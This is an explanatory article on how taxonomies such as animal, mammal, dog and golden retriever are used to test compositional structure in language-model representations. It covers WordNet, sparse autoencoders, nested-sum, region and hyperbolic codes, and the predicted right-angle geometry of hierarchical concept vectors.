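# Concept hierarchies such as animal, mammal, dog and golden retriever as a test of compositional structure in neural representations

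## What is a concept hierarchy, and why use one to test theories of neural representation?

A concept hierarchy, or taxonomy, orders concepts from broad to narrow by the is-a relation: a golden retriever is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have long used such hierarchies to describe how word meanings are related. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inside of neural networks, now use them as test cases. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and these researchers want to know whether the lists have parts that correspond to parts of a concept. For instance, the list for "dog" might consist of the list for "mammal" plus something particular to dogs. A small taxonomy makes the question precise because hardly anyone disputes how its concepts are related.

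### The is-a relation and WordNet

One concept stands in the is-a relation to another when every member of the first is a member of the second. When two concepts are adjacent in the hierarchy, the broader one is the parent and the narrower one is the child, so mammal is the parent of dog. The relation is transitive, so if golden retrievers are dogs and dogs are mammals, we can infer that golden retrievers are mammals. It is also one-way, since many mammals are not dogs. Children of the same parent, such as dog and cat, are siblings, and in a simple tree nothing belongs to both.

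Linguists call the relation hyponymy. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives a test for it that needs no theory, in which x falls under y if native speakers of English accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". The paper adds that a child concept inherits all the features of its parent and has at least one more, which distinguishes it from its parent and siblings. For example, a maple has the features of trees in general, and the hardness of its wood helps to distinguish it from other trees. This makes the definition of a child look like addition, and much of the research on neural networks is about whether their vectors add up in the same way.

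WordNet is a lexical database of English that a group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. The word "board" appears in one synset with "plank" and in another with "committee". The is-a links join synsets, so they connect meanings rather than spellings. When Miller (1995) described the database in *WordNet*, it held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses. A noun synset usually has only one parent, so the nouns form something close to a tree. The path upward from dog passes through canine, carnivore, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate and chordate before it reaches animal, so the familiar four-step chain leaves out several levels. Princeton no longer develops WordNet, though community projects maintain versions of it. It has faults as a model of concepts, but it gives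 experimenters thousands of is-a links that other people wrote without neural networks in mind.

### Collins and Quillian's semantic network

The idea that a mind or a machine might store its knowledge as a tree of is-a links is older than WordNet. In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian was building a program to understand text and needed a compact way to store what it knew. The psychologist Allan Collins thought the program was a possible model of human memory, and in 1969 the two published a test of it. *Semantic Memory Redux*, by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, describes a network in which terrier has an is-a link to dog and dog has one to mammal, while a property such as "breathes" is stored only at the animal node. Collins and Quillian called this way of saving space cognitive economy. It makes some facts slower to retrieve, because to confirm that an Airedale breathes, a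 person has to follow the links from Airedale through dog and mammal to animal. If human memory works this way, people should take longer to verify sentences that span more levels. In the first experiments they did, by about 75 milliseconds per level, according to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*.

Later results conflicted with the tree model. Kumar (2020), in *Semantic memory*, points out that the model could not explain why people confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", even though both sentences span a single link. Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found a case involving the category mammal in which the distance effect was reversed, according to a short summary on the forum of Cedrus, a company that makes software for psychology experiments. By 1975 Collins and Elizabeth Loftus had replaced the strict hierarchy with a web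 of links of varying strength.

The main rival theory had no stored is-a links. It treated a concept as a bundle of features, so a person decides that a robin is a bird by checking the features of birds against those of robins. As Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978) explained in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, a network model looks up "a robin is a bird" and infers "a robin is an animal" by transitivity, whereas a feature model computes both. To test the two theories without the confusions of familiar words, Murphy and colleagues taught people invented hierarchies and timed their answers. Answers slowed with distance in the hierarchy in only one of four experiments, the one in which people had memorised the hierarchy as pairs of category names. The researchers concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason along it but avoid doing so when possible.

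A tree correctly describes how dogs, mammals and animals are related, but a person's memory or a neural network may or may not be organized as a tree.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. Activations contain several hundred numbers in small models and thousands in large ones. The model also has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token after the last layer, it scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's unembedding vector, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

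Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the final activation after some text about a golden retriever is (5, 4). If the unembedding vector for "dog" is (1, 1) and the one for "car" is (0.6, −0.8), then "dog" scores 5 + 4 = 9 and "car" scores 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, so the model is much more likely to predict "dog".

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In the toy model, let (1, 0) be the direction for animal and (0, 1) the direction for dog. The activation (5, 4) is then five units of animal plus four units of dog, and the dot product with each direction recovers the 5 and the 4. In a real network, a direction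 is usually spread over many of the numbers in the list, so nobody can identify the features just by looking at them.

Both axes of the toy model are taken, but a third feature, vehicle, can use a slanted direction such as (0.6, −0.8). A text about a truck, with vehicle at strength 5, gives the activation (3, −4). The dot product with the vehicle direction is 5, as it should be, but the dot product with the animal direction is 3, even though the text mentions no animal. Packing more features than dimensions into a space is called superposition, and it causes false readings like this 3.

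The overlap between features falls quickly as dimensions are added, because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial data, fits 16,384 feature directions into 768 dimensions. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, its average feature overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.15, compared with 0.6 for animal and vehicle in the toy model. False readings also seldom add up, because few features are present at any one time.

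A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the packing. Its encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for each of many units called latents. It sets negative strengths to zero, and in many designs weak ones too. Its decoder has one dictionary vector per latent and tries to rebuild the activation by multiplying each vector by its latent's strength and adding the results. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately with few active latents, using either a penalty or a fixed quota to keep the number low. In the toy case, a successful SAE would learn the directions for animal, dog and vehicle as its three dictionary vectors. If its animal latent set every reading below 4 to zero, it would be inactive for the truck and still active for the retriever. Researchers don't give an SAE the features to look for. They guess what a latent stands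 for from the texts that activate it, and in a real language model they have no list of true features to check the guess against.

### Why a taxonomy makes a good test

Researchers agree on the parts of a taxonomy, but not on the parts of most things a language model might represent, such as the tone of a paragraph or the purpose of a question. The chain from golden retriever to dog to mammal to animal contains three direct is-a links, and transitivity implies three more: golden retriever to mammal, golden retriever to animal, and dog to animal. A researcher can estimate something from adjacent pairs and then check it on pairs left out of the estimate. The tree also provides false statements to test, since every link fails when reversed and siblings exclude each other. A method that detects "is a mammal" in every input will fail on those cases.

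Words like "dog" and "animal" are also common in training text, so if a model's vectors contain no trace of the hierarchy, unfamiliarity with the words is unlikely to be the reason. "Golden retriever" is harder to test, because a model with no single token for the phrase has no single unembedding vector for it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of an earlier method by Park and colleagues, which handled only single-token concepts.

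Hierarchies are also a demanding test because the narrower property never occurs without the broader ones. A text that involves a golden retriever also involves a dog, a mammal and an animal. Most methods for finding features work best when features occur independently. A method optimized only to reconstruct activations from few features won't necessarily separate "dog" from "golden retriever" as a person would, and earlier studies had found that SAEs perform poorly on hierarchical features.

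### Real words and synthetic features

Researchers use these taxonomies in two ways. Some choose real words from WordNet or a similar source, collect the vectors that a trained language model assigns to them, and test whether the arrangement of the vectors matches the tree. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, for example, goes beyond animals to pairs such as Babe Ruth and baseball player, and beyond unembedding vectors to the activations of inner layers. These researchers know the labels but not how the network represents the concepts, so a negative result is hard to interpret. The network may organise the concepts in some other way, or the researchers may have estimated the vectors badly.

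Others build synthetic data and need no language model at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso begin with their 16,384 directions, which are random apart from an adjustment that pushes them further towards perpendicular. For each artificial activation they draw at random which features fire and how strongly, and then apply the tree. If a parent is off, its children are switched off too:

strength of child ← strength of child × (1 if the parent is active, otherwise 0)

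If several siblings would be active together, one is chosen at random to stay active and the others are turned off, since "dog" and "bird" should not both be active for a single creature. A child's strength also scales with its parent's. The standard version has 128 trees, in which each feature has four children, down to three levels below the root. The trees contain 10,880 features, and another 5,504 features belong to no tree. An average sample has about 34 active features. The activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a small constant vector.

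In such data, "dog" is just a convenient name for a feature that can fire only when its parent does, and may not fire even then. The tree constrains when features fire but not their directions, so the direction for "dog" has no special relation to the direction for "animal". An activation for a golden retriever still contains all the levels, because every ancestor must be active and adds its own part to the sum.

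Because the true feature directions and firings are known, the experimenter can measure how closely each SAE latent matches a true feature and how often it fires when it should. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. The data obey the linear representation hypothesis by construction, which is the situation SAEs were designed for, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success is weaker evidence, because a real model's features may not behave like the synthetic ones. These experiments evaluate only the SAE method, and finding out how a language model represents concepts such as dog and mammal requires experiments on real words.

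## What would count as compositional structure in a network's activations?

Testing whether a language model builds "dog" out of "mammal" requires first deciding which arrangements of vectors would count as building. Philosophers of language usually call a complex expression compositional if its structure and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. This definition works for "brown dog", but *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is hard to apply to activations. Nothing in an activation marks where one part ends and the next begins. The words in a taxonomy don't show the parts either, since "dog" does not contain "mammal". The definition also allows any rule for getting from the parts to the whole, including a dictionary of idioms that maps the words "kick the bucket" to a meaning, even though people don't consider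 that idiom compositional.

Elmoznino and colleagues instead propose a ratio of two program lengths. Let Z be a table of a network's vectors, and let W be the list of symbols that describes them most concisely. K(Z) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs Z, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z when given W.

compositionality of Z = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

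The ratio is high when the vectors take a long program to write out but a short rule turns the symbols into vectors. If the rule is a lookup table, it is as long as the vectors it lists, so the ratio is low. The ratio is also low for a network that assigns the same vector to every word, because those vectors take only a short program to write out. Nobody can compute the ratio exactly for a real network, because that would require searching through all possible programs. Still, it makes compositionality a matter of degree and ties it to the reuse of parts.

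### Rival codes for the chain

Correct answers about dogs don't show that a network's vector for "dog" has parts. The network could answer just as well with unrelated vectors for animal, mammal, dog and golden retriever. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, so the vector for "dog" would be no more similar to "mammal" than to "teapot". Later layers could still store the fact that dogs are mammals, much as Quillian's program stored a link between two nodes.

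In a nested sum, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a part specific to the child, so every mammal's vector contains the same mammal component.

An attribute code also adds up parts, but the parts are properties that unrelated concepts can share. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) gives wings, beaks, size and colour as examples, and a weighted sum as the usual way to combine them. This code doesn't need a part that stands for "mammal", but mammals would still be near each other because most of them have fur and four legs, as in the feature-bundle theory of human memory.

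Atypical members of a category, such as whales, distinguish the two additive codes. With a nested sum, a whale should be closer to a dog than to a shark, because the whale and the dog share the mammal component. The whale may well be closer to the shark in an attribute code, because of its fins and size.

Other codes do not use addition. They can represent a concept as a region of space, with the region for dog inside the region for mammal, or as a point in a curved space, where distance from the centre corresponds to how specific the concept is.

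### The nested sum in numbers

Let e1, e2, e3 and e4 be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and build the chain by adding one at each level:

animal = e1
mammal = e1 + e2
dog = e1 + e2 + e3
golden retriever = e1 + e2 + e3 + e4

The coordinates of animal are (1, 0, 0, 0), those of mammal are (1, 1, 0, 0), and those of golden retriever are (1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way. Animal and mammal have a dot product of 1 and lengths of 1 and √2, so their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

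| Pair | Steps apart in the tree | Squared distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal, mammal | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| mammal, dog | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| dog, golden retriever | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| animal, dog | 2 | 2 | 0.58 |
| mammal, golden retriever | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| animal, golden retriever | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |

Squared distance equals the number of steps between two concepts in the tree, but cosine similarity is a poor measure of it. The cosine between adjacent concepts rises from 0.71 for animal and mammal to 0.87 for dog and golden retriever, because concepts lower in the tree have more parts in common. Mammal and golden retriever are two steps apart, but their cosine is also 0.71.

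Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that this construction works for any tree. They wanted to explain why, after a suitable linear transformation of the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, squared distances between the words of a sentence roughly matched the number of steps between them in its parse tree. An exact version needs a new dimension for every node except the root, so WordNet's 82,000 or so noun concepts would need more dimensions than a language model has. But they point out that random directions work nearly as well in a large enough space. A network could therefore give each child a random, meaningless offset from its parent, and its distances would still approximately match the tree.

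Whether the parts are perpendicular in a trained model is a separate question, and Park and colleagues have a theoretical argument about it. The nested sum also implies that broad branches account for more of the variation among words than narrow ones. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports such a coarse-to-fine pattern for WordNet subtrees, both in older word2vec vectors and in language models.

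### Regions and curved space

Distance is symmetric and the is-a relation isn't, which is the main reason for using regions. Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, gave each concept a list of non-negative numbers and counted x as a kind of y when every number in x is at least as large as the matching number in y. Each concept then owns a cone of points that stretches away from it towards infinity, and its descendants lie inside. The four vectors above happen to satisfy this rule too, so one set of vectors can be both a nested sum and a containment code. Vendrov and colleagues measured violations with a penalty:

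penalty for "x is a y" = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

The penalty is 0 for "a dog is a mammal" because dog is at least as large as mammal in every coordinate. It is 1 for "a mammal is a dog" and 3 for "an animal is a golden retriever". Vendrov and colleagues learned a list of 50 numbers for each WordNet concept from the is-a links alone, then tested them on 4,000 withheld links and on corrupted versions of links. The method classified 90.6% correctly, compared with 84.2% for a version that used a symmetric cosine instead of the penalty.

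Cones for sibling concepts overlap, even when nothing belongs to both concepts. If cat is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and dog is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the point (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) lies in both cones and would be both a dog and a cat. *Shadow Cones* (2023) makes this objection with "canine" and "feline". In *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018) proved a probabilistic form of it, in which learning that something is a plant can never lower the probability that it is a dog. They replaced the cones with boxes, which have both a lower and an upper limit in each dimension. In one dimension, mammal could run from 0 to 0.5, dog from 0 to 0.2 and cat from 0.3 to 0.5, so that dog and cat both lie inside mammal without overlapping.

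Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, started from a shortage of room. The number of nodes in a regular tree grows exponentially with depth, but the circumference of a circle on flat paper grows only in proportion to its radius, so the lower levels get crowded. In hyperbolic space the circumference grows exponentially too. Nickel and Kiela used a model of that space in which all points lie inside a ball of radius 1, with this distance between u and v:

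d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Near the edge of the ball, the denominator approaches zero and distances become very large. For example, if two points lie at right angles to each other, each at an ordinary (Euclidean) distance of 0.99 from the centre, the formula puts each of them 5.3 from the centre and 9.9 from the other. The direct route is only slightly shorter than the route through the centre, which is 10.6. Distances in a tree are similar, because the only path between leaves on different branches goes up to their common ancestor and down again. General concepts therefore belong near the centre and specific ones near the edge.

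Hyperbolic space represents the WordNet noun hierarchy much better than flat space in very few dimensions, but not in 100. Nickel and Kiela, who reported a very large advantage, ranked all other WordNet nouns by their distance from each noun and scored how near the top its true ancestors came, with 100% as a perfect score. Hyperbolic vectors scored 82.3% in five dimensions, while flat ones scored 2.4% in five and only 16.8% in 200. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, could not reproduce the flat results. Using the released code, they got 88.9% for flat vectors in 50 dimensions and 91.7% in 100, where hyperbolic vectors scored 89.2%. They got low scores again when they forced the flat vectors to stay inside a ball of radius 1, and they suspect that the original experiment did the same. Activations in language models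 have far more than 100 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is no reason to expect curved space there.

A hierarchy can be fitted perfectly in three dimensions if it doesn't have to be encoded as distance. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) places the 1,182 concepts of WordNet's mammal subtree in the spacetime of special relativity and reads the is-a links from which points could send a light signal to which others. The algorithm scatters the concepts at random in space and then, apart from a repair step for misplaced ones, adjusts only their times, so a concept's position in space need not reflect its meaning. Like the cones, boxes and hyperbolic points, these positions are derived from the is-a links themselves. They therefore show that a space can hold the tree, but not that a network trained on text stores it that way.

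*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how tree-like the distances between hidden states are in ten trained, open-weight language models. The test splits four points into two pairs, adds the distance within one pair to the distance within the other, and repeats this for all three possible splits. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so the gap between them measures how far the distances are from tree-like. The gap was usually large in the middle layers and smaller in the final ones. The points were tokens from maths problems, code and other prompts, so the result is little evidence about concepts such as animal and mammal.

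Another problem with using this test for a taxonomy is that a code with no hierarchy can score better than one with a hierarchy. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated vectors of equal length are all about the same distance apart, so the three sums are nearly equal and the gap is close to zero. For the four-vector chain, the sums are 2, 2.73 and 2.83, a gap of 0.10, because the chain matches the tree only in squared distance.

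### Why a good fit proves little

Any set of vectors can be written as a nested sum, even if the network has no compositional structure. We can choose any vectors for the leaves, the concepts at the bottom of the tree, and define each parent as the mean of its children and each child's own part as the child minus the parent. The parent plus the part then equals the child by definition. For example, if dog is (4, 0) and cat is (0, 2), then mammal is (2, 1), the dog part is (2, −1) and the cat part is (−2, 1). The sums would also hold if we replaced cat with an unrelated concept such as teapot. The constructed parent can also resemble its children. The mean of two perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each, the same as animal and mammal in the table.

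*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) measures compositionality by choosing a rule for combining parts, such as addition, and searching for the part vectors whose combinations come closest to the network's own vectors. The remaining distance is the error. If every input has a different description in terms of parts, and the researcher may pick the rule after seeing the vectors, some rule always brings the error to zero, so the researcher has to commit to a restricted rule beforehand. For a taxonomy, even committing to addition is too weak. If the vector for dog is the vector for mammal plus an offset specific to dog, that offset can always be chosen to make the sum exact, and the same is true for every other child concept.

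### Nesting and recombination

A tree with four branches at each of three levels has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 leaves. A nested sum needs one part vector for each of the 4 nodes at the first level, the 16 at the second and the 64 at the third, or 84 in all. Because there are more part vectors than the 64 leaf vectors to be fitted, the sum can always fit them exactly.

A set of 64 objects might cover every combination of 8 colours and 8 shapes. If the vector for each object is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, such as red plus square, then 16 parts account for all 64 vectors. Most sets of 64 vectors can't be broken down this way, so a good fit is informative. It also lets us predict the vector for a red square by taking the vector for a red circle, subtracting the one for a blue circle and adding the one for a blue square.

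Both are sums of parts, but only the second reuses its parts freely. In a tree, the part for dogs appears only in the dog branch. A tree can still shorten a description somewhat if the parts at lower levels are short vectors, because the position of "mammal" is then a fair estimate of the position of "dog", and the correction takes less information to specify than the full position. Elmoznino and colleagues have much larger savings in mind. With reusable parts, the length of the rule grows only with the number of parts, rather than with the number of combinations as it does for a lookup table.

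Recombination enters a taxonomy when the same contrast turns up on different branches. A puppy is a young dog and a kitten is a young cat. In a pure tree, "puppy" is a child of "dog" and "kitten" is a child of "cat", and their own parts have nothing to do with each other. If the network uses a single "young" vector for both, then

puppy − dog = kitten − cat

and a researcher can predict the vector for "kitten" from the other three words. Elmoznino and colleagues describe the general case, in which a given change to the description always adds the same vector to the representation. In the numbers used above, let cat be e1 + e2 + e5 and let "young" be e6. Puppy and kitten then share three of their four parts and have a cosine of 0.75. With a separate "young" part for each species they would share two, and the cosine would be 0.5. Foal and calf could serve as further checks. A code like this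 is a tree in its upper levels and an attribute code for age, so finding one kind of structure doesn't rule out the other. Plain addition has limits of its own, since it cannot distinguish a green square beside a blue triangle from a green triangle beside a blue square.

### Tests that a network could fail

A useful test is one that the mean-of-children trick would fail. The simplest such test withholds words. A researcher can estimate the mammal component from dog, cat and horse, then look for it in otter and whale, with robin as a control. Averaging guarantees a fit only for the words used in the estimate. Withholding is-a links is a weaker test, because many of them follow from the remaining links by transitivity. In the experiment by Vendrov and colleagues, a baseline that applied transitivity without any learning scored 88.2%, close to the 90.6% their method scored.

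A researcher can also estimate the mammal component twice, once from pets and once from sea mammals. The two estimates must be the same if the network represents concepts as nested sums, but they could be quite different if it uses an attribute code, with fur dominating one and fins the other.

The most demanding test is to change the part of the activations for one level while the network is running and see which answers change. Swapping the dog part for the cat part should affect answers about barking but not answers about being warm-blooded. Upper levels are harder to test because it isn't always obvious what the right result would be. For example, subtracting the mammal part, e2, from dog leaves e1 + e3, a non-mammal animal with everything particular to dogs, and it isn't obvious how the network should answer questions about it.

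In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) ran tests of this kind on five image networks, using concepts that recombine instead of nesting. They started from conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set for concepts, including that concepts are constituents of other concepts and act as causes in thought. Their images belonged to 18 invented classes with names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles, so 8 simple concepts made up all 18 classes.

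The networks' class labels followed the intended visual properties about 98% of the time. Lovering and Pavlick then trained simple classifiers to read a single property, such as layout, from the activations for some of the classes, and tested them on the other classes. Accuracy was around 75% when each property value came from only one training class, against a chance level of 33% or 50%, and it was higher with more training classes. The activations therefore have much the same component for "vertical" in ovals as in rectangles. When they deleted the direction that best separated the values of one property, the classifier for that property fell to about chance, while those for the other properties mostly kept working.

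The deletion did not affect the naming of classes as expected. Without layout information, the system should have confused "dax" with the classes that differ from it only in layout, but in all five networks it still told them apart far better than chance. One explanation is that the activations hold a separate representation of each whole class, and the labels depend on that rather than on the parts. Another is that the deletion left some layout information behind, since it removed only one direction and only linear information. Removing more directions damaged every property at once. Under either explanation, a classifier's success at reading "mammal" from the activation for "dog" would not show that the network uses a mammal component when it answers a question about dogs.

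### What a compositional code does for generalisation

Much of the interest in compositionality comes from the hope that it helps with new cases, as when someone who knows "pink" and "elephant" can imagine a pink elephant. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) worked out how far this holds for a simple learner that keeps its representation fixed and learns only how to weight it. They call a representation compositionally structured if the dot product of two inputs' representations depends only on how many components the inputs share. They proved that, on a new input, such a learner can only add up values it has attached to components and combinations of components that occurred in training.

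The learner can in principle discover a hidden number for each item and add the numbers for a new pair. But it cannot infer that A matches C from learning that A matches B and B matches C, because whether two items match is not a sum of one value for each. It can make the similar-looking inference from A > B and B > C to A > C, because each item's rank can be a single value. An is-a chain resembles a ranking, but siblings such as dog and cat have no rank relative to each other. In a 2024 version of the paper, Lippl and Stachenfeld also showed that networks that change their features during training can solve the matching task.

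Even when the right answer is a sum, a learner may get new combinations wrong. Training tends to spread weight over every feature that could help, including features specific to one combination, which are no use for new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one of their examples, the learner reproduced all the training sums, but by their formula its answers to new sums are only two thirds of the correct size, so 3 + 3 comes out as 4. The outputs of convolutional networks trained on images of digits shrank in a similar way. In another task, a cue that was right for two thirds of the training cases became a shortcut, and the image networks did worse than chance on the combinations left out of training.

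A nested sum has the same weakness. Suppose a linear readout is trained only on "dog", for which the answer to "does it produce milk?" is 1, and it uses the smallest weights that fit. The weight spreads equally over e1, e2 and e3. "Cat", which shares two of the three parts, then gets 0.67, and "eagle", which shares only the animal part, gets 0.33. The correct values are 1 and 0. The mammal component makes the right generalisation possible, but the readout must be trained on other mammals and on birds before it puts the weight on that component.

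Generalisation does not prove that a network has a compositional code either. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate. In each pair, one network described objects in strings of symbols and the other reconstructed the objects from the strings. Pairs with more compositional languages lost less accuracy on new objects, but they also tended to be worse at the task overall, partly because some used trivial languages, such as one that sends the same message for everything. Other pairs did well on new objects even though their languages scored poorly for compositionality. A language model could likewise be right about unfamiliar mammals without a nested sum in its activations.

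## What geometry is predicted for animal, mammal and dog, and is it found?

The nested sum is only one of the codes a language model could use. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that a version of it follows from how concepts should control the next word. If a researcher can make a model more likely to name an animal without changing which animal it is likely to name, then the vector for mammal must be the vector for animal plus a part perpendicular to it. Park and colleagues found these right angles, to a good approximation, in the unembedding vectors of two language models. However, the right angles appear only after whitening, and some of the agreement comes from the way they estimated the concept vectors.

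### Scores and odds

A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, then

P(y) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / (sum of exp(λ · γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

P(dog) / P(car) = exp(λ · (γ(dog) − γ(car)))

In the toy model from the first section, "dog" scored 9 and "car" scored −0.2, so the odds of "dog" over "car" are exp(9.2), or about 9,900 to 1. Steering, which adds a vector v to the activation, multiplies these odds by exp(v · (γ(dog) − γ(car))), whatever the text. The odds stay the same only if v is perpendicular to the difference between the two unembedding vectors.

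### Choosing what counts as a right angle

Training does not determine which vectors are perpendicular. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that many different sets of vectors give the same predictions. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every activation by 10 leaves every score unchanged. But the perpendicular unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98.

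They therefore chose the angles based on meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and sex are separable, because English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". The contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not separable, because a word can't switch to French and to Russian independently. A causal inner product replaces the dot product so that separable concepts are perpendicular.

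Finding one directly would take a long list of concepts and good estimates of their vectors. Park and colleagues took a shortcut. They assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, they could build a causal inner product from the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Using it is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products:

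g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

The activations get the opposite transformation, so the predictions do not change. In the new coordinates, the direction from "king" to "queen" among the output words is also the direction to add to an activation to switch from male to female. Before whitening, the two directions are generally different.

The condition on separable concepts doesn't fully determine the coordinates, because it leaves one number free for every dimension. Park and colleagues set all these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them. The coordinates matter for the hierarchy, because the right angles disappeared when the later study centred the vectors without whitening them.

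### The requirement on "animal"

Park and colleagues define a hierarchy by giving each attribute a set of tokens. The set for mammal includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One attribute is subordinate to another if all of its tokens belong to the other's set, so mammal is subordinate to animal. A contrast, such as dog against cat, is subordinate to mammal because both sides are mammals. The contrast between living in a house and living in water and the contrast between mammal and bird are not subordinate to each other, because neither falls entirely within one side of the other.

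Under their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding any positive amount of it to any activation makes an animal word more likely and leaves the probabilities within every separable or subordinate contrast unchanged. For example, adding the vector must not change the odds of mammal against bird. If it made mammal words more likely relative to bird words, it would represent a mixture of animal and mammal.

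### Why every animal word has the same projection

Let a be a vector that meets this requirement. "Dog" and "cat" are both animal words, so adding a must not change the odds between them. Those odds are multiplied by exp(a · (g(dog) − g(cat))), which equals 1 only if

a · g(dog) = a · g(cat)

The same argument works for any two animal words, and for any two words that aren't animals, such as "car" and "flower". So the dot product with a takes only two values across the whole vocabulary. The value for animals is the higher one, since adding a must make animal words more likely. Moving the origin of the unembedding space sets the lower value to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of a so that

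a · g(y) = ‖a‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

They call this result a theorem about magnitudes because it gives a concept's vector a length as well as a direction. Subtracting the vector for animal from the vector for mammal would make no sense without lengths. In slides for a conference talk on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) draw the result as a line with "flower" and "car" at one point and "tiger" and "dog" at another.

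According to the theorem, how typical something is of a category doesn't affect its projection. "Robin" and "ostrich" have exactly the same projection on "bird", as do "whale" and "dog" on "mammal". Park and colleagues expect the projections in a trained model to scatter around the two predicted values, with a spread that is small compared with the gap between them.

### Four right angles

Four statements about angles follow. In each one, the concept on the left is perpendicular to the one on the right:

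(a) animal ⟂ mammal − animal
(b) animal ⟂ bird − mammal
(c) animal − plant ⟂ bird − mammal
(d) mammal − animal ⟂ dog − mammal

The first is the main one. Let m be the vector for mammal. The magnitude theorem gives the dot product of each word with m and with a, and subtracting the second product from the first shows how m − a affects the word's score.

| Word | With m | With a | With m − a |
|---|---|---|---|
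| dog (a mammal) | ‖m‖² | ‖a‖² | ‖m‖² − ‖a‖² |
| eagle (another animal) | 0 | ‖a‖² | −‖a‖² |
| car (not an animal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding m − a to an activation raises the odds of "dog" against "eagle". It does not change the odds of "dog" against "cat" or of "eagle" against "salmon", because both words in each pair shift by the same amount. So m − a represents the contrast between mammals and all other animals. That contrast is subordinate to "animal" because both sides are animals, so moving an activation along the vector a must not change the odds of a mammal against another animal. Therefore a and m − a are perpendicular.

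The last step relies on the causal inner product, because only this choice of inner product relates vectors for output words to vectors for steering activations. The requirement about odds makes the vector a perpendicular to differences between output word vectors, such as "dog" minus "eagle", but m − a is a steering vector.

The other statements take less work. Since "animal" is perpendicular to both mammal − animal and bird − animal, it is also perpendicular to bird − mammal, which is the difference between them. "Plant" is perpendicular to bird − mammal too, because making plants more likely should not favour birds over mammals, and this gives (c). For (d), let d be the vector for dog. By (a), the squared length of a difference between two concepts on the chain is the difference between their squared lengths, so

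‖m − a‖² + ‖d − m‖² = ‖d − a‖²

By Pythagoras's theorem, the angle at mammal is a right angle.

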